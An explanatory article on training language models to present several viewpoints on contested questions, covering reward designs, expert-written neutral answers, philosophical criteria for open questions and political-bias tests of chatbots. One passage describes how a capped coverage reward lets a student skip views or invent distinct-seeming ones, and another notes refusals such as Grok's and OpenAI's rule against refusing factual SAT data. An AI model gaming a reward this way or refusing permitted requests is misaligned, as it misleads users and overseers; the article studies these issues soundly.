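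In a test with paraphrased references, this method found all the correct pairs in 94.4 percent of cases, compared with 81.6 percent for the best of four small language models used as judges. Paraphrases are easier to match than independently written arguments, so the method is probably less accurate on real answers.

#### From matches to rewards

The coverage reward starts at 0.3 for any coverage below 20 percent and rises by 0.3 at 20, 40, 60 and 80 percent, up to a maximum of 1.5. An answer also earns up to 0.3 if its perspectives differ from one another and up to 0.2 for following the format. The answer in the example has a coverage of two thirds, which earns 1.2. Its three sentences make two distinct points, which earns 0.1. If the formatting is perfect, replacing the repeated sentence with the argument about taxes would raise the total to the maximum of 2.0.

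The reinforcement learning method, GRPO, compares each answer's reward with the rewards of other answers to the same prompt:

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / sd(R).

Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Suppose a list has five perspectives, and four answers cover four, three, two and one of them. If all four answers are well formatted and free of repetition, their rewards are 2.0, 1.7, 1.4 and 1.1, and their values of A are about 1.3, 0.4, −0.4 and −1.3.

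An answer that covered all five perspectives would also get 2.0, since the coverage reward stops rising at 80 percent. The student therefore has no incentive to include the last view on a list of five, or the last two on a list of ten. Inventing views doesn't lower the reward either, as long as they differ from the others, because the reward includes coverage but not the validity measure that Wu and Bodhwani pair with it.

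Without the smaller reward for distinct perspectives, coverage was about the same, but the answers kept getting longer during training. Giving that reward as much weight as coverage reduced the coverage score on lists of five from 54.6 to 43.7. Without one-to-one matching, the score on those lists was 39.4.

### Does the student cover human views or GPT-4's list?

Fu and colleagues tested the students on ValuePrism situations and on OvertonBench, whose viewpoints come from survey participants. The ValuePrism score is an entailment model's average estimate of the probability that an answer implies a reference perspective. In the table, "prompted" means the prompt asked for several perspectives.

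| System | ValuePrism (0–100) | OvertonBench, adjusted (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, prompted | 27.2 | 0.326 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, OP-GRPO | 46.7 | 0.359 |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B, OP-GRPO | 47.2 | 0.428 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prompted | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| Modular Pluralism | 39.2 | 0.389 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted | 39.2 | 0.441 |

The three-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 16.6 on ValuePrism with a plain prompt that did not ask for several perspectives. After training, it scored 46.7, higher than every system that had only been prompted, including GPT-5.4.

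But the references in this test come from the same source as the training data. Fu and colleagues call them human perspectives, but GPT-4 wrote them. Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues had people check a tenth of the entries, and all three annotators approved 91 percent of those. That supports the relevance and quality of the entries, but it doesn't show that any group of people holds each view or that the lists are complete. Crowd workers who were asked to add missing considerations suggested some only 0.35 percent of the time, which may mean that little was missing or that people find omissions hard to notice.

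The prompts also gave the trained students an advantage. The prompted models had to consider historical, technical, ethical, social, economic and future-oriented viewpoints, but the references list values, rights and duties, which are the categories the students had learned to use. In one sample answer, about playing video games at work when there is nothing to do, the perspectives include "Right to leisure" and "Duty to self-care". Part of the gain therefore probably comes from learning the categories used in the references.

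On OvertonBench, the three-billion-parameter student scored only 10 percent higher than the same model with a prompt, and it scored below both GPT-OSS-20B and Modular Pluralism. Its gain on ValuePrism was 72 percent, but the two scales measure different things, so the percentages are only roughly comparable. On OvertonBench's 15 political questions, the student's score rose only from 0.258 to 0.273. The larger Qwen student improved much more, from 0.265 to 0.363 on the political questions, so some of the skill carries over to human viewpoints.

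Even that test relied on a model's predictions, with Gemini 2.5 Flash judging the answers. The original judge predicts whether a person would feel that the whole answer represents their view, which can favour one-sided answers. Fu and colleagues changed the instructions so that the judge checks whether the answer contains at least one clear perspective that matches the person's view. That is a sensible test of inclusion, but it doesn't show that the person would feel fairly represented.

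The advantage over Modular Pluralism also depends on the entailment model. With one alternative entailment model, the small Qwen student scored 25.8 on lists of ten perspectives and Modular Pluralism scored 26.0. GPT-5.4 rated answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as clarity and depth, and gave the student an average of 4.54 and Modular Pluralism 4.40, but its instructions did not mention fairness to the people described.

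### Learning from a few hundred expert answers

In a second approach, people write the target answers. *Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues, 2025) trained a model of about 20 billion parameters on only 300 examples covering 89 topics that are controversial in the United States. An earlier version, *Improving Neutral Point of View Text Generation through Parameter-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025), identifies the model as PaLM 2.

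Four writers of different religions and backgrounds researched each topic, wrote answers and criticised one another's drafts. They followed Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy, under which editors should describe disputes without taking part in them. If they could not agree on an answer after two rounds of revision, they dropped it. They also deliberately wrote one-sided answers, because reinforcement learning can use bad examples as well as good ones.

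Three to five annotators then rated each answer's neutrality from 0 to 5. Neutral, well-written answers scored highest. On the US drinking age, an answer that only complained about the law scored 0. One that described arguments for keeping the age at 21 and for lowering it to 18, with details about brain development and legal adulthood, scored 4.33.

#### Training a small add-on

Hoffmann and colleagues compared training all of the model's weights with training an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model. If W is one of the model's weight matrices, with d rows and d columns, the adapted model uses

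W + BA,

where B has d rows and four columns, and A has four rows and d columns. Training then adjusts 8d numbers instead of d². If d is 4,000, that is 32,000 numbers instead of 16 million. With so few adjustable weights, the student has less capacity to memorise 300 examples.

The best method had three steps. The researchers fine-tuned an adapter on the 132 highest-rated answers, trained a reward model on all 300 answers and their ratings, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the adapted model's reward. Skipping the first step made the results much worse.

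The table shows the percentage of answers with each property on 300 questions about 30 topics that were not in the training data. Every prompt asked for a neutral answer, and both reinforcement learning methods started from a fine-tuned student.

| Training | Neutral | Supporting details | Oversimplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7 | 30.7 | 57.0 |
| Fine-tuning, all weights | 92.3 | 53.7 | 53.3 |
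| Fine-tuning, adapter | 97.7 | 66.0 | 31.3 |
| Reinforcement learning, all weights | 95.0 | 62.9 | 38.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, adapter | 99.3 | 86.0 | 9.3 |

Imitating 132 good answers was thus enough to make nearly all the student's answers neutral. A developer who can get answers this good from a teacher may need only ordinary distillation to make a student's answers neutral. Reinforcement learning mainly added detail and reduced oversimplification.

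The adapter also transferred better to new topics. The student with all its weights fine-tuned gave supporting details in 80.0 percent of answers on familiar topics but only 53.7 percent on new ones, while the best student gave them in 84.9 and 86.0 percent. The best student also no longer depended on the instruction to be neutral. Without that instruction, 94.0 percent of its answers on new topics were neutral, compared with 43.0 percent for the untrained model.

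People rated the training examples, but a language model labelled the students' answers. That model agreed with the human labels on 95 percent of the training examples. On new topics, the two adapters differ in neutrality by five answers out of 300, which is small compared with the labelling model's error rate. They differ much more in detail and oversimplification.

More detailed answers did not necessarily explain each view more fully. In an example about gerrymandering (drawing electoral districts to favour a party), the fine-tuned student gave two arguments for each side. The student trained with reinforcement learning cited a court ruling and the number of states with laws against the practice, but reduced the dispute to one sentence. Hoffmann and colleagues also warn that the models can invent details. Their measure of supporting details rewards specific information, so a student could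 score well on it with false details.

### Reasoning through several roles

A student can also consider several views before it answers. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions*, trained four models that write out their reasoning first. Their method, MultiRole-R1, needs no separate teacher. The model names roles likely to disagree about a question, such as different nationalities or stakeholders, and reasons several times from each role. Software keeps the most common answer for each role and joins the reasoning of three roles into one text. After fine-tuning on 2,700 such texts, the model goes through reinforcement learning with the reward

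R = δR_acc + (1 − δ)R_div,

where R_acc measures accuracy, R_div measures diversity, and δ sets the balance between them.

On GlobalOpinionQA, the collection of international surveys, an answer counted as accurate if it matched the recorded answer for the role. The table shows the percentage of accurate answers at each stage.

| Model | Before training | After role fine-tuning | With accuracy reward | With diversity reward added |
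|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 32.6 | 43.1 | 47.2 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.4 | 48.2 | 48.6 | 49.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 36.8 | 51.0 | 51.7 | 54.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.1 | 50.3 | 51.4 | 51.7 |

Fine-tuning on reasoning from several roles raised accuracy by about 11 points on average, and the diversity reward added only about 1. The main comparison does not include a model fine-tuned on similar reasoning from a single role, so it is unclear how much of the 11 points came from having several roles.

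The diversity reward averages eight features of wording and structure, such as vocabulary and variation in sentence length, so it does not measure viewpoints either. Still, on GlobalOpinionQA, the reasoning contained slightly more different answers with the diversity reward, an average of 2.07, compared with 1.91 after role fine-tuning and 1.73 after reinforcement learning for accuracy alone. But the reward lowered the smallest model's accuracy on ethical dilemmas from 69.5 to 66.8 percent.

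Wang and colleagues report that, across all tasks, accuracy had a correlation of 0.74 with diversity and 0.55 with length. But most of those tasks have one correct answer for every role. On GlobalOpinionQA, the four models' correlations average about 0.54 for diversity and 0.52 for length, so there is little sign that diversity was the better predictor on questions of opinion.

Keeping only the most common answer for each role also removes disagreement within the role, such as Republicans' differing views on education spending. The tests are multiple-choice, so they don't show whether a student that reasons through several roles is also better at writing answers that set out several views.

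### The costs of multi-view answers

Every additional view makes an answer longer or leaves less room for the others. After OP-GRPO, the small Qwen model's summaries averaged 327 tokens, about twice the length of its answers to a plain prompt but much shorter than GPT-OSS-20B's 897 tokens. A 327-token summary of ten views has room for about 33 tokens, or one sentence, on each. Hoffmann and colleagues limited their examples to one or two paragraphs because earlier research had found that readers prefer short answers. They acknowledge that this limit makes the examples less complete and oversimplification harder to avoid.

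Users differ in how long they want answers to be. In interviews for *LLMartini* (2025), a study of people who use several chatbots, some liked DeepSeek's detailed, structured answers, while others found them too long and preferred Gemini's shorter ones. Participants also valued considerations they had not expected, which supports including less familiar views. The interviews did not focus on contested questions, so they are only a rough guide to how much of a political debate people want to read.

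#### Formulaic lists

OP-GRPO encourages formulaic answers. Each line in the perspective block begins with the same phrase, and the student earns a small reward for repeating the perspectives' names in the summary. One sample answer from Fu and colleagues discusses stealing from a corrupt government to repay the people it robbed. It lists 13 perspectives, but at least five are versions of the objection that theft is wrong or illegal: the rule of law, personal integrity, the right to property, the duty not to steal and the duty to uphold the law. Another perspective is that the theft might invade officials' privacy, which is unlikely to be anyone's main objection. The summary then goes through the list in order, one sentence at a time. A reader could get the impression of a wide debate without learning which disagreements matter most.

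#### Equal space for unequal positions

The coverage reward gives every view on the list the same credit. With the four Pew answers as references, "should not be done" would count as much as "top priority", which has nearly 14 times as much support. If the views were weighted by support instead, "top priority" and "important" would account for 87.8 percent of the total. That is already enough for the full coverage reward, so mentioning the other two views would not increase the student's reward. It may be better to give each view equal credit but require the answer to include how common each one is, using survey figures where they exist.

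Wikipedia's policy asks editors to indicate the relative support for opposing views. Hoffmann and colleagues instructed the model that labelled neutrality to look for proportionate treatment, but gave it only the question and the answer, with no data on how many people held each view. They also departed from Wikipedia by letting writers present widespread moral positions on equal terms with scientific studies, so that people would feel the answers represented their views.

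#### Weak statements of each view

An answer can include a view but state it so blandly that its supporters would hardly recognise it. *More Is Not More* (2026) compared opinions that models wrote with and without detailed personas. On why some men are uncomfortable with assertive women, the opinions written without personas tended to be abstract and uniform in tone, while those written with personas referred to personal experience and specific behaviour. A single teacher summarising every side in its own voice is likely to produce the abstract, uniform kind.

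Models told to take a side don't always take it. To produce the answers for their Malaysian study, Chua and colleagues told one model to agree with each prompt, another to disagree and a third to be diplomatic. On sensitive prompts, the answers were sometimes hedged or noncommittal whatever the instruction. A reward based on matching sentences to a list could give full credit to a hedged version of a view.

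Human writers can do better, but the work is hard. Some of the four writers in the neutrality project talked to friends and relatives with radically different views to understand the reasons for those views. All four reported distress or a loss of motivation at some point. The researchers suspect this came from arguing for positions the writers fundamentally opposed.

#### Answering a different question

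A student that always gives several views may also ignore what the user asked for. In one test prompt, the user opposed online anonymity and asked for arguments against it. The untrained model gave five, while the fine-tuned student gave two and then set out the case in favour. Someone preparing for a debate might find the second answer less useful, but it scores better on the neutrality measure. To avoid this, a developer could add one-sided requests with one-sided target answers to the training data, so that the student learns to give one view when the user asks for one and several when the question is open.

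## Which questions should get one answer, and which several?

Before a student model can learn to give several views on open questions and one answer on closed ones, somebody has to decide which are which. Schoolteachers face the same task, and philosophers of education have argued about it for decades. They call teaching *directive* when the schoolteacher tries to persuade pupils that a claim is true or false, and *non-directive* when the schoolteacher wants pupils to understand the claim and its rivals but does not steer them towards any. For a language model, the nearest equivalents are a target with one answer and a target with several.

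Tillson (2017), in *When to teach for belief*, worries that the distinction has little practical use if it depends only on intentions, since two schoolteachers could behave identically while intending different things. He considers looking instead at which answers a schoolteacher may mark right or wrong. Training marks a model's output in this way at every token, whatever the developer intends. If every training example on school spending argues for more of it, arguments against it are marked wrong.

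### Three criteria for an open question

Philosophers of education have proposed three main criteria:

- **Behavioural:** a question is open if people disagree about it.
- **Political:** a moral question is open if the public values of the state, meaning its commitment to basic rights and liberties, neither commend nor condemn either side.
- **Epistemic:** a question is open if reasonable people can hold contrary views on it, which requires a rationally defensible case on each side.

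*Should we teach homosexuality as a controversial issue?* (Hand, 2007) defends the epistemic criterion, which Robert Dearden proposed. *Reading Task* (Aldridge, 2026), a teaching guide to Hand's article, explains why Hand rejects the other two. The behavioural criterion would make even the shape of the earth controversial, because some people deny that it is round. The political criterion fails for healthy eating, because schools are right to encourage a good diet even though what people eat is a private matter that the state should not control.

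The table applies the criteria to a settled scientific finding, a value dispute and a policy question that mixes facts and values.

| Criterion | Are humans warming the climate? | Can it ever be just to execute a murderer? | Should the federal government spend more on schools? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | Open | Open | Open |
| Political | Not designed for factual questions | Depends on the country's basic rights | Open |
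| Epistemic | Closed | Open, if both sides have a defensible case | Partly open |

The behavioural criterion is the easiest to apply, because a developer only has to count answers. Much of the research on pluralism in language models relies on it at least in part. Radharapu and colleagues set a 70 percent limit for their questions without consensus, and Sorensen and colleagues' definition of a reasonable answer refers to "significant swaths of the population". The criterion's weakness is that opinion can change without any change in the evidence. A campaign that persuaded a third of the public that the climate is not warming would turn a closed question into an open one, and the next student model would learn to present both sides.

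The political criterion gives different results in different countries. The second question is closed where the constitution forbids execution, because execution is then contrary to public values, but it may stay open where the law allows execution.

The epistemic criterion handles the climate question well, but somebody has to judge which arguments are defensible. In his own example, Hand examines three arguments that homosexual acts are morally wrong, finds that none is rationally defensible, and concludes that schools should teach that such acts are morally acceptable. Under this criterion, a moral question can therefore get one answer even when millions of people disagree about it. A developer who applied it worldwide would sometimes overrule the majority in a country.

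Tillson thinks Hand's two main arguments for the criterion fail, and he defends it only for "momentous" propositions, those on which a false belief does serious harm. Among the other critics he summarises, Hess and McAvoy argue that a political criterion is sometimes appropriate for political questions, and Gregory wants schoolteachers to concentrate on how people form and check beliefs instead of the beliefs themselves. In *Revisited* (2026), Hand surveys the objections of the intervening years and answers one that he calls the "value worry".

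Warnick and Spencer Smith (2014), in *The Controversy Over Controversies*, object to relying on one criterion and argue for flexibility, including "soft-directive" teaching. For questions near the boundary, developers could borrow this idea by writing targets that might set out the rival views fairly, then state which has better support and how strong that support is. None of the usual kinds of pluralism describes such an answer, because it includes several views but does not treat them equally.

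### False balance and false closure

False balance means giving two sides similar weight when the evidence strongly favours one. The usual worry is that readers will take equal space to mean equal support. A wrongly balanced answer can also make balanced answers to other questions less informative.

Suppose half the questions people ask are open and half are settled. If a model gives two-sided answers to 95 percent of open questions and 5 percent of settled ones, a reader who sees a two-sided answer can be 95 percent sure that the question is open. If the model gives two-sided answers to 95 percent of both kinds, the chance that the question is open stays at 50 percent after the reader sees the answer. Readers would have the same difficulty with a student model trained to present several views on everything.

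Readers' ratings may not reveal that an answer has misled them about the evidence. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and his coauthors found that users considered a model's answers less biased and of higher quality when the prompt told it to be neutral. One neutral answer, on the death penalty, acknowledged uncertainty and gave strong arguments from both sides. That supports a two-sided format for value disputes. But ratings of bias and quality measure how fair an answer seems, and an answer can seem fair while giving readers a wrong idea of the evidence. If people also like balance on settled questions, a reward model trained on their ratings would encourage balance on those questions too.

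On a settled question, the answer that best meets Stray's standard of equal approval from opposing sides could likewise be falsely balanced. Stray offers the standard as a default for when we lack more specific knowledge, and we have such knowledge about climate warming.

The opposite error, false closure, presents a live dispute as if it had one answer. Stray describes an experiment by Potter and colleagues in which people talked about politics with several language models. The models were told to include their own "subjective thoughts" but not to persuade anyone. After the conversations, people of all political orientations were more likely, by up to two percentage points, to say they would vote for Joe Biden. Stray does not count the shift itself as evidence of bias. It may be legitimate if good arguments caused it, but not if the models left out important information or perspectives.

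Developers will sometimes be unsure whether a question is open, and the two errors need not be equally harmful. Let p be the probability that the question is open, a the harm of closing an open question, and b the harm of opening a closed one. Giving several views does less expected harm when

p > b/(a + b).

If the two errors are equally bad, the developer should present several views whenever the question is more likely open than not. If false balance would be four times as harmful as the other error, the developer should do so only when p, the probability that the question is open, is above 80 percent. For a claim that a vaccine causes a disease, b, the harm from false balance, could be very large because people might refuse a safe vaccine. For the existence of parallel universes, neither error does much damage. Tillson gives a similar reason for treating momentous propositions differently,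 although he does not use a formula. A soft-directive answer may be better than either extreme when p is near the threshold.

A question can also be sensitive and still have a single correct answer. OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 version includes an example in which a user asks for average scores on the SAT, a US college admissions test, by ethnicity and parents' education (OpenAI, 2025). The approved answer reports the figures and adds that they reflect underlying factors such as access to good schooling. Refusing to answer counts as a violation. The student model needs only one target for the figures because there is one set of them, but it may need several for explanations of the differences.

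### Splitting a mixed question

Most policy questions combine facts and values. Whether the federal government should spend more on schools depends partly on what the money would achieve and partly on how much people value that achievement compared with other uses of the money. A developer can separate the two before writing any targets:

1. List the claims on which each side's case depends.
2. For each claim, ask whether evidence could settle it even among people with different values.
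3. If evidence has settled it, write one statement of the finding.
4. If evidence could settle it but has not, write one statement of what researchers know and how uncertain they are.
5. If the claim depends on values, write several answers, or one answer that sets out several positions.

The fourth step is easy to miss because disagreements about facts can look much like disagreements about values. Suppose researchers disagree about how far an extra $1,000 per pupil raises test scores. A developer could train the student on one confident answer that the money works and another that it is wasted. Each would teach the student to be more confident than the evidence allows. A single answer that gives the range of estimates and the reasons for the disagreement would be more accurate than either.

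The right target also depends on who disagrees. Robertson, as summarised in a post on the U.S. Intellectual History Blog, distinguishes disputes among experts from disputes between experts and a significant part of the public. When experts disagree with each other, the factual target should describe the uncertainty. When the dispute is between experts and the public, the target should state the experts' finding, and can add that many people doubt it and explain why, without suggesting that the experts are evenly divided.

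With a distributional target, every example can contain the same facts. On education spending, every answer would give the same account of what extra money achieves, then argue for one of the four Pew positions. Each position would appear in proportion to its public support. The student would learn to vary its position while keeping its account of the evidence the same.

But surveys do not separate the two parts. Some of the 3.9 percent who oppose the spending may believe that money makes no difference to schools, while others may think the states should pay. If research showed that money does help, the first group's reason would be wrong, but people could still oppose the spending for the second reason. The developer could keep the position and attach only reasons that the evidence does not contradict. The survey share would then overstate how many people hold the position for those reasons,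 and nobody could correct it without asking respondents why they chose their answer.

Factual questions and value judgements are also harder to separate than the list of steps suggests. Deciding that test scores are the right measure of a good school is a value judgement, and so is deciding which findings to mention. Stray points out that a text can deceive using only true facts. For example, an account of school spending that covered every benefit and no costs would pass a fact check and still favour one side. People who disagree about the policy should therefore check the factual part as well as the part about values.

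The parts of the answer then have to fit together. As the discursive dilemma showed, majority answers to separate claims can add up to a position nobody holds. An answer can avoid this by linking each conclusion to its premises. For example, it could say that people who consider schooling a national responsibility have reason to support federal funding if it raises attainment, while people who consider schooling a matter for the states may still oppose the funding.

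### What developers aim for

OpenAI's published rules make objectivity the default but allow exceptions. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on the document's second version, lists a rule to assume an objective point of view and another to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), users and developers can override the default only with explicit instructions. A direct request for one side should therefore change the answer, but a hint about the user's politics should not.

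For training targets, this means a neutral answer to an ordinary question and an answer from a single viewpoint when one is requested. It would have prevented the mistake of Hoffmann and colleagues' student model, which gave both sides to a user who had asked only for arguments against online anonymity. OpenAI also commits never to use hidden instructions in its own products, such as ChatGPT, to intentionally compromise objectivity.

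A developer cannot tell from any of this which questions are open. OpenAI acknowledges that intelligence alone is not enough to determine what trade-offs a model should make on ethics and values, and gives that as a reason for writing explicit rules that people can debate. It treats its Model Spec as a target, usually set zero to three months ahead of current behaviour. Its released models do not fully follow the Spec, partly because training can lag behind new rules or teach something unintended.

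OpenAI has also published an evaluation of political bias. According to the press article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views*, the evaluation looks for several faults, including answers that express political opinions as the model's own, answers that amplify a user's emotional language, and one-sided coverage of contested topics. The article criticises OpenAI for never defining bias. Even with a definition, checking for one-sided coverage depends on a list of contested topics. A model could score well by balancing every topic on the list, including topics that do not belong on it.

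An executive order from President Donald Trump requires US federal agencies to buy only AI that is ideologically neutral. Világgazdaság's *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says Democrats fear such regulation could push models to the right. The requirement could also affect the public if a company sells agencies the same model that everyone else uses.

A developer who wants to comply with a requirement that models be "neutral" still has to decide which criterion to train for, because the word could mean either. The behavioural criterion would require a model to present both sides of any dispute that divides the public, even one about a settled finding, whereas the epistemic criterion would have the model state the finding.

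Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had changed significantly in response to shifting politics in Washington.

### Two tests of what the models do

In June 2026, the *Washington Post* put political questions to six models, using a method developed by researchers at Stanford and Dartmouth. The *Post* limited each answer to 30 words, and journalists judged whether it contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The table gives the percentages Business Today reports for four of the models.

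| Model | Only left-leaning | Both sides | Only right-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80 | 17 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43 | 57 | 0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 40 | 27 | 33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7 | 93 | 0 |

The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments 70 percent of the time. Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab markets as conservative, did so 50 percent of the time. GPT-5.5 supported higher taxes on the wealthy and single-payer healthcare, and argued against the death penalty, which a majority of Americans have supported for decades.

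The percentages are consistent with a test of 30 questions, where each answer counts for about 3 percentage points. If so, Grok would have given 12 left-leaning answers and 10 right-leaning ones, a difference that could easily disappear with other questions. The gap between GPT-5.5, with 5 two-sided answers, and Gemini, with 28, is much too large to disappear that way. Newer models have since come out, so the figures describe the models of mid-2026, not the current ones.

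GPT-5.5's results are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's stated aim of objectivity by default, but a score of 100 percent for both sides would not be ideal either. The Decoder notes that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights. On those questions, the test would count a correct one-sided answer as biased. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory, which was that it could strengthen the economy. Including that argument could count as welcome balance or false balance, depending on the criterion.

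#### The Swedish study

A larger study seems to contradict the *Post*. Chalmers University of Technology announced it in October 2026 under the title *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground*. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) gave six models 77 writing tasks on each of 107 proposals before Sweden's parliamentary election. The tasks ranged from essays and speeches to tweets, and the proposals from a meat tax to leaving the European Union. Each prompt came in a neutral, a positive and a negative version, for a total of 148,302 requests.

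Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the texts by whether they supported the proposal, opposed it or were balanced. The table shows, for each model, the number of proposals, out of 107, for which at least half the texts from neutral prompts fell into one category.

| Model | Entirely supportive | Balanced | No category with half |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Chat Latest | 2 | 77 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27 | 43 | 37 |
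| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 31 | 55 |
| Mistral Large | 31 | 22 | 54 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 38 | 11 | 58 |
| Grok 4.3 | 50 | 9 | 48 |

GPT's texts were also mostly supportive, with some reservations, on five more proposals. No model mainly opposed any proposal.

Bruinsma and colleagues then calculated each model's average position on every proposal, from −2 (complete opposition) to +2 (complete support), and compared these positions with those of Sweden's eight parliamentary parties. The centre-left Social Democrats were numerically closest to all six models, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

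#### Why the results differ

The Swedish study measured support for a proposal as written, and its neutral prompts seem to have encouraged that support. The paper's example is a request for an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the euro. Since some proposals come from the left and others from the right, a model that tends to support whatever the prompt mentions will score near the middle on average, even if few of its texts are balanced.

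Two proposals about gender show this happening. One would introduce a third legal gender, and the other, politically opposite, would repeal the Gender Recognition Act. On average, the models other than Grok supported both, scoring +0.83 on the first and +0.79 on the second. Grok opposed the first (−0.46) and supported the second (+1.92), a consistently conservative position. The *Post* asked models a question and let them choose a side, which makes a consistent lean easier to see.

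In the comparison with parties, each party position is coded as −2, −1, +1 or +2, never zero. A model that always wrote perfectly balanced text would always score zero, so it would be closest to the party with the mildest positions. Being closest to the Social Democrats could therefore reflect the strength of that party's positions as well as their direction.

Averages also hide variety within a model. Grok's average of −0.46 on a third legal gender came from 11 texts entirely in favour, 1 mostly in favour, 25 balanced, 17 mostly against and 20 entirely against. Grok also refused three times. A developer who used Grok as a teacher would get a range of positions on this proposal, but much of that range would probably come from the writing task rather than from public opinion.

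Both tests included DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3. DeepSeek was often one-sided in both, so the results differ mainly in whether its one-sided texts lean in one political direction overall. In Sweden, its average distance was 1.72 from the Left Party and 1.75 from the nationalist Sweden Democrats.

GPT's results are harder to explain. It gave mostly one-sided answers to the *Post* and mostly balanced texts in Sweden, where it could use up to 1,024 tokens. The *Post*'s 30-word limit may have caused the one-sided answers, although Gemini fitted both sides into that limit almost every time. The tests also used different versions of GPT, different languages and different issues, so researchers would have to vary one factor at a time to find the cause. A developer who asks a teacher model for short answers should check that they are as balanced as its long ones.

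When the Swedish prompts asked for texts supporting the proposal, 83 to 93 percent of the texts supported it, and when they asked for texts opposing it, 97 to 99 percent opposed it. A model that gives only one side by default may therefore still be able to give the other when asked, which agrees with earlier studies of prompting for opposite sides.

Both tests have weaknesses in how they judged answers. Journalists sorted the *Post*'s answers into left and right, and Bruinsma and colleagues had prepared 540 texts for two people to check their classifier but had not finished the check. They also sent each prompt without conversation history, whereas a real chatbot may know a lot about its user's opinions.

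### Whose disagreement counts?

The same answer can be left-wing in one country and moderate in another. Bruinsma and colleagues note that all the models leaned towards the Democrats in a similar US test. They suggest that political context explains part of the difference between the Swedish and US results, since Sweden is generally further to the left on taxes and welfare.

Which questions are contested also depends on the country and the date. GPT-5.5's support for single-payer healthcare put it on one side of an American dispute about whether a public system should cover everyone. The healthcare question on the Swedish list presupposes a public system and is about whether central government should run it. An American developer's list of contested questions would include the first dispute and probably miss the second. The Swedish list also includes a question about leaving NATO, which Sweden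 could not have done before it joined in 2024.

To consult a wider population about its rules, OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world for *Collective alignment* (2025). They largely agreed with the Model Spec, and OpenAI changed some rules where they did not. A sample of that size gives little information about individual countries. If 1,000 people came in equal numbers from 20 countries, each country would have 50 people in the sample, and about two of them would hold a view with 3.9 percent support in that country.

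Every kind of target depends on a choice of population. A majority target depends on who votes, a distributional target on whose distribution of opinions it copies, and a multi-view answer on whose views are common or reasonable enough to include. Answers from named viewpoints require a list of viewpoints, and a list of Democrats and Republicans would be little use for Sweden's eight parties. Even a single factual answer relies on experts to say that the matter is settled.

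A developer can state the population and date in the target. "In December 2018, 54 percent of US adults called education spending a top priority" will still be true after opinion has changed, and the target for a prompt about Sweden can give different figures. But many users will ask about school spending without naming a country. The student model will then have to reply with a clarifying question or default to one country, probably the one that appears most often in its training data.
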